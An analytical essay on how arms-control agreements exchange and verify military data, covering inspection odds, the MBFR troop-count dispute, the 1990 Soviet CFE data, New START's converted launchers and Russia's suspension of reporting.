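Suppose a state declares 100 sites and lies about five of them, and inspectors visit ten sites a year, chosen at random. The chance that all five false sites are among the 90 they don't visit is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58 per cent, so they have about a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one. If they draw ten sites from the full list again the next year, the chance of missing all five both times is 0.58 × 0.58, or about 34 per cent, so they have about a 66 per cent chance of visiting at least one over the two years.

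This calculation assumes that inspectors who visit a false site will discover that it is false. That is reasonable when they are counting covered cones from five metres away. It is less reasonable at a large depot, where a clerk can explain away 20 extra vehicles. The chance of discovery falls a good deal if inspectors notice a false site only half the time:

| False sites out of 100 | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance over two years |
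|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 42% | 66% |
| 5, if inspectors notice half the time | 23% | 40% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% |

A state that wants to hide 50 tanks should therefore put them all at one site rather than ten at each of five. An undeclared site would be even better, since inspectors who choose from a list of declared sites will never go there. But satellites are more likely to notice a large concentration of tanks, or activity at a supposedly empty site.

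In the American debate over New START, critics argued that ten warhead inspections a year were too few. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists replied with a similar calculation, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprints. He calculated that if Russia put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of finding one of them, rising to about 90 per cent if Russia overloaded 20 per cent. He thought that no one would see much military difference in a force 10 per cent larger or smaller, so it would matter little if inspectors missed small violations.

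Real inspectors use intelligence to choose sites rather than pick them at random. If a satellite picture shows unusual activity at one base, they have good reason to go there first, which improves their odds of catching a violation if the intelligence is sound. They still need to make some unpredictable visits, or a state could cheat safely wherever satellite pictures showed nothing suspicious.

A 42 per cent risk of detection may deter one government and not another, depending on what each would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Robert Gates, the defence secretary at the time, told the Senate that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage by cheating, partly because of the inspections and partly because enough American forces would survive an attack. He did not claim that inspectors would catch everything.

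### When inspectors can see too much

Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch nearly all cheating, and their salaries would cost far less than an arms race, yet states seldom agree to such inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help their own government fight or outbuild the state they are inspecting.

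In their model, one country might arm in secret while another watches it. For an agreement to work, the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, and what the watcher learns must not make it prefer attacking to keeping the agreement.

Some invented numbers illustrate the first requirement. Suppose the two countries are together 100 better off under the agreement than if it collapsed, and the watcher gives the other country all 100 as a reward for complying. A secret arms programme costs 5 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. Having the new weapons would be worth 325 more to that country than being caught and punished. Its expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 325 − 5, or 60.

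The cheater loses the reward of 100 if its programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapons, or if the watcher catches the programme before then. If the watcher catches an unfinished programme with probability t, the expected loss is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8t). This equals 60 when t is 0.5, so the watcher has to catch unfinished programmes at least half the time. If its satellites can do that, the two countries can make an agreement without inspections.

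If satellites are not good enough, the country has to let inspectors in, and the second requirement applies. Suppose everything the two countries dispute is worth 1,000. The watcher could get 600 by attacking while the other country is closed to inspectors. The inspected country could get 360 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Any agreement has to give each side at least what it could get on its own, which takes 960 of the 1,000 and leaves 40 to spare.

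Suppose inspections would catch 60 per cent of cheating. If what the inspectors learn raises the value of an attack from 600 to 620, an agreement is still possible. If it raises the value to 660, the two sides' minimum demands add up to 1,020, and no division of 1,000 can satisfy both. Less intrusive inspections would expose less, but they might catch cheating less than half the time. In that case no level of access satisfies both governments, even though both would be better off without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both countries can arm and both can inspect.

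*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence can make an agreement easier to monitor but can also give the watcher more military intelligence. If that intelligence raises the value of an attack faster than better sensors raise the chance of catching cheating, an agreement becomes harder to reach.

### Battleships, missile factories and palaces

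The naval treaties between the two world wars fit the model well. The great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to detect. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany after 1919, but the British government feared that inspectors in Britain would discover how little it had in its stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of the shortage, it might stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

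The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows how a change in procedure can save an agreement. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that this would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. They suggested instead monitoring a single Soviet missile factory with a sensor that would detect any banned missile leaving it but would not reveal the design of permitted ones.

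Moscow's change of mind about inspections is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect military strength. The missiles and factories were the same, but the leaders now saw less danger in having them inspected. If the danger of inspection depends partly on which officials a leader believes, the theory is hard to test, because anyone can explain failed talks afterward by saying the danger must have seemed too great.

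Historians can also explain the same refusal in different ways. Baliga and Sjöström described Saddam Hussein as keeping up doubts about his weapons to deter his enemies. Coe and Vaynman reject that account and argue that he obstructed inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow him and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had placed its own people on earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam could have had both motives, but recordings of his meetings directly support Coe and Vaynman's argument, since officials on them discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime.

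One remedy is to use a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but another government's spies joined their team. A state that has seen this happen has good reason to refuse similar inspections.

### Covered warheads and shared telemetry

New START's warhead inspections gave the inspecting side the warhead count it needed and little else. American satellites had already located the silo, and covers hid the shape of the warheads, which might have revealed something about their design. Russia also told the inspectors how many warheads it had declared for every missile at the base, but the treaty already required it to state those numbers. The visit therefore added little that would help in an attack, though it gave the inspectors a chance to detect a false declaration.

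The treaty covered less where the two sides could not check a number without exposing the secrets around it. After Russia refused access to its storage bunkers, the two sides agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict that decision, although the rule also suited each side for other reasons.

Telemetry is another test case, because it was less useful for checking compliance under New START than under START I but still contained secrets. Under START I, each side needed the other's telemetry to work out how many warheads a new type of missile would count as carrying. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, telemetry also helped to show whether a test involved a new type of missile that the treaty banned. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile and did not ban new types. Gates said that the United States no longer needed telemetry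 to monitor compliance.

Telemetry could also help an opponent judge how well a missile performs or design defences against it. Because the two governments had less to gain from the data and still something to lose, they agreed to share it for the same number of launches each, up to five a year. The side that carried out the tests chose which launches to share. If it made 12 launches, it could keep back the data from the seven that interested its rival most, whereas in a warhead inspection the rival picked the missile. The negotiators could accept this because no treaty limit depended on the telemetry. A government that received only the AI evaluation results its rival had chosen to share would have the same problem, and it might have no other evidence.

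### What the public could see

The United States and Russia told each other far more than they told anyone else. American officials knew which Russian missile was in which silo. The public got three totals for each country every six months: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads attributed to them, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The treaty let either government publish these totals, but coordinates, site diagrams and unique identifiers stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them. The United States also published a more detailed breakdown of its own forces.

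These rules kept the details from third countries and from anyone who might attack or sabotage a base. They did not hide Russian silos from the United States, which already had their coordinates. The rules may also have made both governments more willing to be frank, since a clerical error in a confidential list would not necessarily lead to a public accusation.

Outside analysts and other governments, such as Poland's and China's, had only the published totals and had to rely on officials' word for the rest. In August 2011, according to the Arms Control Association, Rose Gottemoeller, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said the new exchanges gave a more detailed picture of Russian forces than earlier ones had. Her claim is plausible, because Russia had not previously disclosed the actual number of warheads on its missiles, but outsiders could not check it.

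### China's reasons for withholding its numbers

China has never published the size of its nuclear stockpile, and its officials and strategists give three main reasons. The first is that a small force is safer if an attacker doesn't know how many missiles to look for. The second is that China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which they consider a better guide to its intentions than a count of warheads. The third is that the United States and Russia, which have most of the world's nuclear weapons, should reduce their own arsenals before asking others for figures. In 2020 Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said China would gladly join negotiations if the United States came down to China's level.

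The argument about survival is strong when it concerns locations. Suppose China has 100 missiles and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of those it can locate. If China declares every location, five missiles survive. If China declares none and the attacker finds only 80, four of those survive along with the 20 it missed, for a total of 24. An attacker would then have to expect nearly five times as many missiles in reply. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept more disclosure because each had hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea, which the other could not find regardless of what was declared.

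American officials and many Western analysts reply that China could publish a total without giving locations. France announced in 2008 that it would have fewer than 300 warheads, and Britain announced a ceiling of 225 in 2010, though neither had a large force. They add that China's force is no longer so small. The Pentagon estimated it at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024.

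Secrecy also makes other governments assume the worst. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite pictures found about 120 new missile silos near the Chinese city of Yumen, and analysts soon found two more large fields, bringing the total to about 300. The satellites could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles. The silos would hold 100 warheads if China put single-warhead missiles in a third of them and 900 if it put three-warhead missiles in all of them, and a planner who arms against the worst case will use the higher figure.

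Even an exact total could help an attacker, though. If China declared 100 missiles, an attacker that had found 100 would know it could stop searching. Without the declaration, it would have to worry about missiles it had missed. Britain moved some way towards the Chinese position in 2021, when it raised its ceiling to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many were operational, arguing that ambiguity made planning harder for an enemy.

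A ceiling avoids much of this problem. If China announced that it would have no more than 800 warheads, rivals who believed the announcement could rule out 1,500 without learning whether they had found every missile. Without inspectors, they could check the announcement only against satellite images, which cannot show how many warheads a missile carries or whether a closed silo is empty.

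## Settling disagreements over the figures

A state that receives a rival's figures compares them with its own estimate, and the two seldom match exactly. If the gap is large, the recipient has to decide whether the rival made a mistake, used a different counting rule or lied, or whether its own estimate is wrong. One such gap helped to prevent agreement in more than fifteen years of talks on troops in Central Europe. The parties settled another dispute, over the Soviet Union's first CFE data, in seven months.

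### The missing 150,000 soldiers

In October 1973, NATO and Warsaw Pact states opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks covered forces in the two German states, the Low Countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO wanted each alliance to cut its ground troops in that area to about 700,000.

According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), NATO initially estimated the Pact's ground troops there at 925,000. The Pact first declared its own figure, 805,000, in June 1976. By then NATO had raised its estimate to more than 150,000 above the Pact's figure.

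To reach the ceiling, NATO would have had to remove about 91,000 soldiers. The Pact would have had to remove 105,000 by its own count, which made the two alliances nearly equal in size. By NATO's count, the Pact would have had to remove more than 260,000, almost three times as many as NATO. Splitting the difference would not have helped, because the Pact would have had to admit to more than 75,000 soldiers it said it did not have and, if NATO was right, would still have ended up almost 80,000 above the ceiling.

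Brady suggests that the two sides may have used different counting rules, with NATO counting everyone in an army uniform and the Pact counting people who did the work that ground forces normally do. A uniformed soldier who spent his service building roads might therefore appear only in NATO's total. This would help explain why the gap was still about 150,000 when both sides updated their figures in 1980. But NATO's figure for the Pact's air forces was also higher, by 17,700, so the two sides cannot merely have divided the same men differently between armies and air forces. Either the Pact left some people out altogether or NATO counted people who were not there.

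NATO's figures were uncertain too. In December 1973, a CIA memorandum (1973) raised the American estimate of all Pact military personnel in the area from 1,040,000 to 1,130,000, based on new evidence and better methods. Almost all the increase was in air and air defence forces. It also listed sorting personnel by uniform as a major problem with the data. The allies did not always agree on the figures. According to an instruction in the CIA's files, American delegates to a NATO conference on the data were to register a reservation if the majority voted for totals much higher than those agreed in June.

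In 1978 the two sides broke their totals down further and found that the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for figures for each division. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to find out how Pact forces were organised. The Pact would have had to reveal real secrets, and NATO could not promise that the extra detail would settle the dispute.

American officials eventually considered making cuts before the two sides agreed on the figures. According to a paper released by the CIA, the president decided to ask Moscow privately whether it would accept verifiable cuts if the West postponed agreement on the data. In December 1985, the West formally proposed small American and Soviet cuts, with intensive monitoring to help establish the true numbers. The Pact refused because it thought the inspections too intrusive for such small cuts, according to the Senate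 report reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. The talks ended on 2 February 1989 without a treaty.

Neither side had needed a treaty badly. The Nixon administration had used the talks to resist pressure in the Senate to bring American troops home, and the Soviet Union had joined them in return for the security conference it wanted. Christoph Bluth finds from newly available archives that the Pact took its position partly because it was trying to keep its military advantages while constraining West Germany's forces.

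Three days before the talks ended, the Pact published its own figures for the weapons of both alliances. These figures still differed from NATO's, but an American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* called them "in the right ballpark". The CFE negotiations that opened that March dealt mainly with weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers.

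### How a consultative commission works

All parties to the CFE Treaty belong to its consultative commission, the Joint Consultative Group, which was to meet in Vienna at least twice a year for four weeks at a time. When one party questions another's figure, the other may explain it, correct it or offer to show the equipment.

The group decides only by consensus, so it cannot rule against a party that objects. New START's commission also needed its members, of which there were only two, to agree. It also dealt with weapons the negotiators had not foreseen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a party worried about a new kind of strategic weapon was to raise it there and seek a resolution.

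The commissions meet in private, which makes it easier for a government to admit an error, as does the confidentiality of New START's detailed lists. Privacy also lets a government test a compromise before defending it at home, or explain details of a weapon that it would not want countries outside the commission to know.

But a government can also use private talks to put off an answer, and discussion will not help if the parties already agree on the facts. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) describes both problems. Belarus said that the host state decides where an inspected site ends, whereas the United States said that the site extends to its outermost natural or man-made boundary. American officials had pursued the matter since 2006 without success. Azerbaijan declared over 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces more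 than its limits allowed, and said it could not fully comply until its conflict with Armenia was resolved. It had reported its breach accurately, and the commission had no power to end it.

### The Soviet data of November 1990

On 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the CFE Treaty, the parties laid out their data books on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, and delegates went around collecting copies. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the delegates' excitement turned to suspicion within days.

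The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks, about half the 41,580 it had reported for July 1988. Its combined total of tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery had fallen from 141,780 to 63,870. It also listed fewer than 1,000 objects of verification, although its negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats in October to expect 1,600. Inspectors could visit 20 per cent of the listed objects in the treaty's first 120 days, so the shorter list reduced their quota from an expected 320 visits to fewer than 200.

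American officials told President Bush that the Soviet Union had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons. Soviet diplomats answered that the army had destroyed, exported or converted some weapons and had moved many more beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not count them. This explanation accounts for almost all of the fall of 20,886 in the number of tanks. The Soviet Union later said it had moved 16,400 tanks east, and it had disposed of more than 4,000 others.

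The move itself should not have been a complete surprise, because the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent details to the American secretary of state, James Baker, on 13 October. A British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament the following March that the move was "not illegal under the treaty" but created a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the treaty's area (Hansard (1991)).

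The Soviet Union had also put three army divisions under naval command. It argued that their weapons did not count because the treaty did not cover naval forces. The other 21 parties replied that the treaty covered these types of weapon whichever service held them. If they had accepted the Soviet argument, any state could have exempted a division by moving it to naval command.

According to the American legal analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the first Soviet data left out more than 6,000 weapons held by the navy and other organisations outside the regular army. The Soviet Union added some of them when it corrected its data in February 1991, but still left out almost 5,500.

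U.S. officials disagreed about the motive. Pentagon officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991) saw "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military. Other officials thought the Soviet General Staff was making a point about the exclusion of naval forces, which the United States had demanded and the Soviet Union opposed.

The consultative group met almost continuously from late November. In Moscow in December, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to count the naval weapons. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him the United States would accept this "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991, after the Soviet Union had submitted its corrected data, Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The dispute held up ratification in the other countries too.

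In May, President Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, to Washington. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that Moiseyev had orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved".

### Counting the weapons without admitting that they counted

The parties settled the dispute in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union made a legally binding statement about the naval and rocket forces, which the other 21 parties accepted, and a separate political pledge about the weapons it had moved east:

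| Where the weapons were | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | What the Soviet Union undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 | To cut an equal number of weapons |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | To cut an equal number of weapons |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | To hold no more than this number, outside the treaty ceiling |
| Moved east of the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | To destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces |

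The navy could keep its 3,738 weapons, but the Soviet Union had to offset them with extra cuts to keep its total within the treaty's limits. The units remained off the list of objects of verification but were open to challenge inspections. Neither side had to give up its reading of the treaty. The drafters called the weapons "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited them.

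The Soviet Union had to make half of the 933 extra cuts in tanks inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5, and Soviet negotiators called it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467. The rules for 753 of the armoured vehicles were more generous, because workers could turn them into look-alikes by replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks.

In the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals by 1995, about a quarter of the number moved there, and to leave enough visible evidence for other states to confirm the work. American and Soviet negotiators understood this to mean evidence that satellites could see. The Soviet Union also promised not to store the other weapons in complete sets that military units could quickly bring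 back to Europe.

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

This solution depended on knowing exactly which weapons were in dispute. The Soviet Union could offset 3,738 weapons with cuts elsewhere, but the MBFR negotiators never established who the missing 150,000 soldiers were. The CFE parties could also settle without deciding who had been right, whereas an agreed starting figure in the MBFR talks would have shown that at least one alliance had been wrong about the balance of forces.

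In 1990, the West could tolerate some remaining doubt about Soviet holdings because inspectors would later check what was left. The Warsaw Pact had rejected similar reasoning in 1985, but in March 1989 Shevardnadze said Moscow would consider any verification measure that applied to both sides.

Even so, the parties might not have reached a settlement without political pressure. The Soviet military held out for six months while the other parties withheld ratification, and gave way only when Gorbachev intervened. The parties could state their objections in the consultative group, but the United States and the Soviet Union worked out the larger bargain outside it, mostly between themselves. The Federation of American Scientists records complaints about this from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany.

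### The 101 American launchers and bombers

When New START's limits took effect in February 2018, Russia complained that the United States had met them partly by leaving out weapons that should have counted. TASS reported the complaint, which concerned 56 submarine launchers, 41 B-52H bombers and four training silos. The U.S. State Department data for March 2019 add up to 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, but the total would have been 901 by Russia's count.

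The United States had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the hatches shut. New START allowed the parties to remove converted launchers and bombers from the count, as the U.S. Department of Defense explains, but the other side had to be able to confirm the conversion. Russia said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were no longer able to carry nuclear weapons.

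The United States answered that it had followed the agreed procedures and that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. That was a strong answer to the charge that crews could refit the tubes, but a less complete one to Russia's claim that it could not confirm the work, because the treaty did not say who would decide if the two sides disagreed. The argument over the silos was about what counted as a launcher. Russia said the United States had renamed "silo training launchers" as "training silos", a category the treaty did not contain, while the United States held that a replica unable to launch a missile was not a launcher.

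The United States was open about the weapons. Its published data listed the 41 converted bombers on a separate line as "equipped for non-nuclear armaments". The two governments agreed on how many tubes and bombers were involved but disagreed on whether they counted toward the treaty's limits.

If the United States had restored all 56 tubes and put an eight-warhead missile in each, it could have deployed 448 more warheads. But it would first have had to refit its submarines, and it could have added warheads more easily to missiles already in service. The dispute therefore probably mattered less to the military balance than one might expect from the figure of 101. It still mattered to the treaty, because those 101 weapons equalled about an eighth of the ceiling.

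In 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides were still discussing the conversions in New START's commission, and Russia had taken the unprecedented step of writing to the US Congress. In February 2021, Russia agreed to extend the treaty without getting the change it wanted. That May, Rodionov, Kolodyazhnyy and Balmforth (2021) reported for Reuters that Russia had repeated the complaint and the United States still said it was in full compliance.

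The United States could have ended the dispute by removing other launchers or disabling the tubes more thoroughly, but it had little reason to make a change it did not think the treaty required. The CFE parties had been able to withhold ratification until Moscow compensated for its naval weapons. New START was already in force, so Russia could not do the same, and it wanted to keep the treaty.

By February 2023 the argument went well beyond the conversions. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) again accused the United States of wrongly excluding more than 100 weapons. It said that Russia had explained its position on compliance through diplomatic channels and was going public because the United States had done so. It also ruled out commission meetings until American policy changed. The two governments had still not settled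 the dispute when New START expired in February 2026.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

Honest mistakes should sometimes raise a total and sometimes lower it. If clerks make 20 unrelated mistakes, each equally likely to go either way, the chance that all 20 lower the total is about one in a million. But one mistaken instruction sent to 20 units could have the same effect, so a one-sided pattern does not prove deceit. A prompt correction is better evidence of an honest mistake, though a state may also correct only what its rival can prove. After other parties questioned its aircraft data in 1990, the Soviet Union added 100 to 200 aircraft to its figures, but Woolsey testified that about 800 were still missing.

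When two states use different definitions, each should be able to state its rule and show how the rule produces its figure. Russia and the United States could do this for all 101 launchers and bombers. The Warsaw Pact never gave enough detail to show how its rule produced its total of 805,000 soldiers.

A state can also choose a definition in bad faith. The Soviet Union listed its naval weapons openly but gained from a reading of the treaty that every other party rejected. In March 1991, Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." Later, the U.S. State Department accused Russia of mislabelling armoured combat vehicles as ambulances. It also said Russia had reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and had then stopped reporting them. The omission is harder to defend as a difference of definition,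 because a vehicle missing from the list has no label for the other parties to see and dispute.

Physical evidence can show that a statement is false without showing that it is a lie. Richard Kerr, a senior CIA official, told the Senate in July 1991 that some Soviet weapons reported as eliminated before the treaty was signed had still been in the treaty area, and that others had reached their destinations beyond the Urals about a month late. *Moscow's CFE data proves to be false* (Gertz, 1991) reports that Kerr thought the cause could have been either deliberate deception or poor accounting. The Soviet army had moved some 57,000 weapons in less than two years, so it could plausibly have lost track of a few trainloads.

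Woolsey called the Soviet data fraudulent, and a senator made the same case in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The senator cited Boris Yeltsin, who had said in June 1991 that Soviet hardliners had falsified weapons figures for 30 years. Yeltsin was the hardliners' political rival, and his general accusation did not show who had falsified the CFE data.

American analysts also had to correct their own figures. Gertz reported that they had reduced their estimate of the gap from 40,000 weapons to 17,000, but according to the Federation's history, the estimate had already fallen to between 2,000 and 3,000 by January 1991. The two accounts may measure different things, because the senator described an estimated gap of 18,000 weapons but conclusive evidence for only about 4,000. Even if the gap was still 17,000, more than half of the original 40,000 had come from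 errors in American estimates.

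## Responding when a party stops reporting

When a state stops reporting, the others can keep sending it their own figures, withhold the same information in return, or leave the agreement. Russia has forced this choice on its partners three times since 2007, under the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and New START.

### Four years of one-sided CFE data

When Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, it stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. It considered the treaty obsolete because it was built around two alliances, one of which had dissolved. The parties had signed an updated version in 1999, but NATO states would not ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova.

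NATO states kept giving Russia their figures for four years. The United States stopped in November 2011, a few weeks before the next annual exchange, and Army Technology reported that Britain and 14 other NATO members had decided to do the same. David Lidington, Britain's Europe minister, told Parliament that Britain would stop meeting its key obligations to Russia for as long as Russia failed to meet its own. Under his wording, Britain's obligations to the other parties remained in place. Victoria Nuland, the State Department's spokeswoman, said the United States was not giving up on the treaty but needed to take some countermeasures after four years.

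Russia did not return while the allies were still sending data or after they stopped. It left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and completed its withdrawal from the treaty on 7 November 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2023). Russia's foreign ministry blamed NATO for the war in Ukraine and objected to the admission of Finland and the possible admission of Sweden. NATO blamed Russia, and its members then suspended the treaty.

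The allies had withheld figures from Russia alone since 2011, but this could work only if no other recipient, including Belarus, passed the figures to Moscow.

### The Vienna Document without Russia

Russia's conduct under the Vienna Document raised the same worry about its data. It stopped hosting inspections in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and stopped implementing the document altogether that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. It then refused to supply its data for 2023.

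Konstantin Gavrilov, who headed the Russian arms control delegation in Vienna, explained the refusal in a letter to the chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation. The Czech Republic had suspended its commitments under the document towards Russia, and Ukraine had said it would not join the 2023 exchange or send certain routine notifications. If Russia reported, he wrote, its data would "for sure end up in the hands of" both countries. He also accused 29 states of sending some notifications late and the Netherlands of dropping Russia from its list of recipients. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, dates the letter to 16 January 2022, but Gavrilov probably wrote it a year later, because it mentions Ukraine's refusal to join the 2023 exchange.

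Russia closed its bases to inspectors in January 2022, before it invaded Ukraine, so the war does not explain the closure. War does give a state an obvious reason not to send its enemy a list of its units, but Ukraine still supplied its data for 2023. By that February, 50 states had reported on time, and Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine had reported late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not reported for years, so Russia was the only new absentee among the 57 participating states.

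*How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (2023) sets out the options for the other states. If they kept reporting, Russia could still read their data. If they excluded Russia, Belarus could pass the data on. If they left the exchange, they would also stop receiving each other's data.

Most of them have kept reporting so far. Each of the 54 states that reported for 2023 could still learn about 53 others. The missing report mattered most to many of them, but a Moldovan or Georgian official still had some use for the rest. In December 2025 the German Federal Foreign Office wrote that Germany and its NATO allies still supported the document, that states other than Russia were carrying out many of its measures, and that Armenia and Azerbaijan were applying it only in part.

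### From paused inspections to a suspended treaty

New START had only two parties, so neither government had a third state to exchange data with if the other stopped.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In June 2022 the United States decided to end the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. Within about a day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection.

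The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, and Russia said it needed one because American visa and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that the clause was meant for problems at particular sites and that Russia had not named any. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, describes both positions. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the consultative commission four days before it was due to start. The two sides could have discussed the matter at that meeting.

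President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation. On 28 February Russia formally told the United States and stopped sending treaty notifications. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Russia's foreign ministry argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010 because the United States was now trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. The ministry also repeated its complaint about the converted American launchers and bombers.

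Russia also objected that Washington was asking to inspect bases that Ukraine had tried to strike with what Moscow alleged was American help (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). This is a stronger argument against inspections than against sending figures, because a visiting team might learn something useful for an attack, but a national warhead total would not help anyone aim at a bomber base.

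The United States called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid. On that view, the treaty still bound Russia, and each missing report was a further violation. The United States could then respond with countermeasures, which international law permits a wronged state to take to bring the other back into compliance, provided they are proportionate and reversible. It could therefore withhold its own data without suspending the treaty or giving up the treaty's limits.

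### What Washington withheld in 2023

American officials had offered to go ahead with the March data exchange despite the suspension, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023), but Moscow said it would not supply its own data. On 28 March, two days before the updates were due, the United States announced that it would withhold its own as well. It kept sending notifications until 1 June, three months after Russia had stopped. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists each step:

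| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspections** | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas and flight clearances, June 2023 |
| **Consultative commission** | Refused to meet from November 2022 | Remained willing to meet |
| **Six-monthly data** | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023, but published its totals in May |
| **Notifications of changes** | Stopped 28 February 2023 | Stopped 1 June 2023 |
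| **Telemetry** | Refused to agree on the number of launches | Declined to supply any alone |
| **Notice of missile launches** | Continued under the 1988 agreement | Continued under the 1988 agreement |
| **Limits on weapons** | Promised to observe them | Promised to observe them |

Some of these measures had little effect on Russia. It had not asked to send inspectors since 25 February 2020, so it lost no planned visits when the United States revoked their visas. To exchange telemetry, the two sides had to agree on how many launches to cover, and they could not do so while the commission was not meeting.

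The case for continuing to report alone was strongest for information that protected the sender. If Russian officers mistake an American test for an attack, Americans may die, so the United States benefits from announcing the test even if it gets nothing in return. A database that lists the warheads at each American base mostly helps Russia. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Air & Space Forces Magazine in March that continuing notifications would also make Russia less likely to misread a movement of American weapons, though he also criticised the decision to withhold the database.

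The State Department later answered that most notifications were mainly meant to help each side verify compliance, especially alongside inspections. That is true of a message about a missile moving from a depot to a repair plant, but it is less convincing for one about a group of bombers changing base, a move that could alarm an officer who had not been told to expect it. The United States kept giving advance notice of major strategic exercises under a separate 1989 agreement, which covered part of this risk.

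Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, defended proportionate withholding as reciprocity. As Bugos reported, he said that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to follow, and that losing the benefits would show it the advantages of returning. John Plumb, an assistant secretary of defence, told a House subcommittee that the administration was also trying to show how a responsible nuclear power should behave. These aims conflict because a state that stops reporting to exert pressure can no longer set an example by reporting.

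The administration tried to do both in May, when it published the three American totals that the treaty limited. The U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2023) described this as a voluntary release in the interest of transparency. The release listed 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Moscow could read these totals, but it still did not receive the rest of the database. The Moscow Times' *Pressing Russia, U.S. Shares Nuclear Warhead Data Under Treaty* (2023) reported that the American statement also pressed Russia to publish its own totals.

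Withholding American data did not persuade Russia to resume reporting. In May the Russian foreign ministry said the suspension "may be reversible", but only if the United States abandoned what the ministry called its aggressive policy. The researcher Heather Williams, whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. If so, the countermeasures had little chance of working, because Moscow must have expected and accepted the loss of American data when it stopped sending its own.

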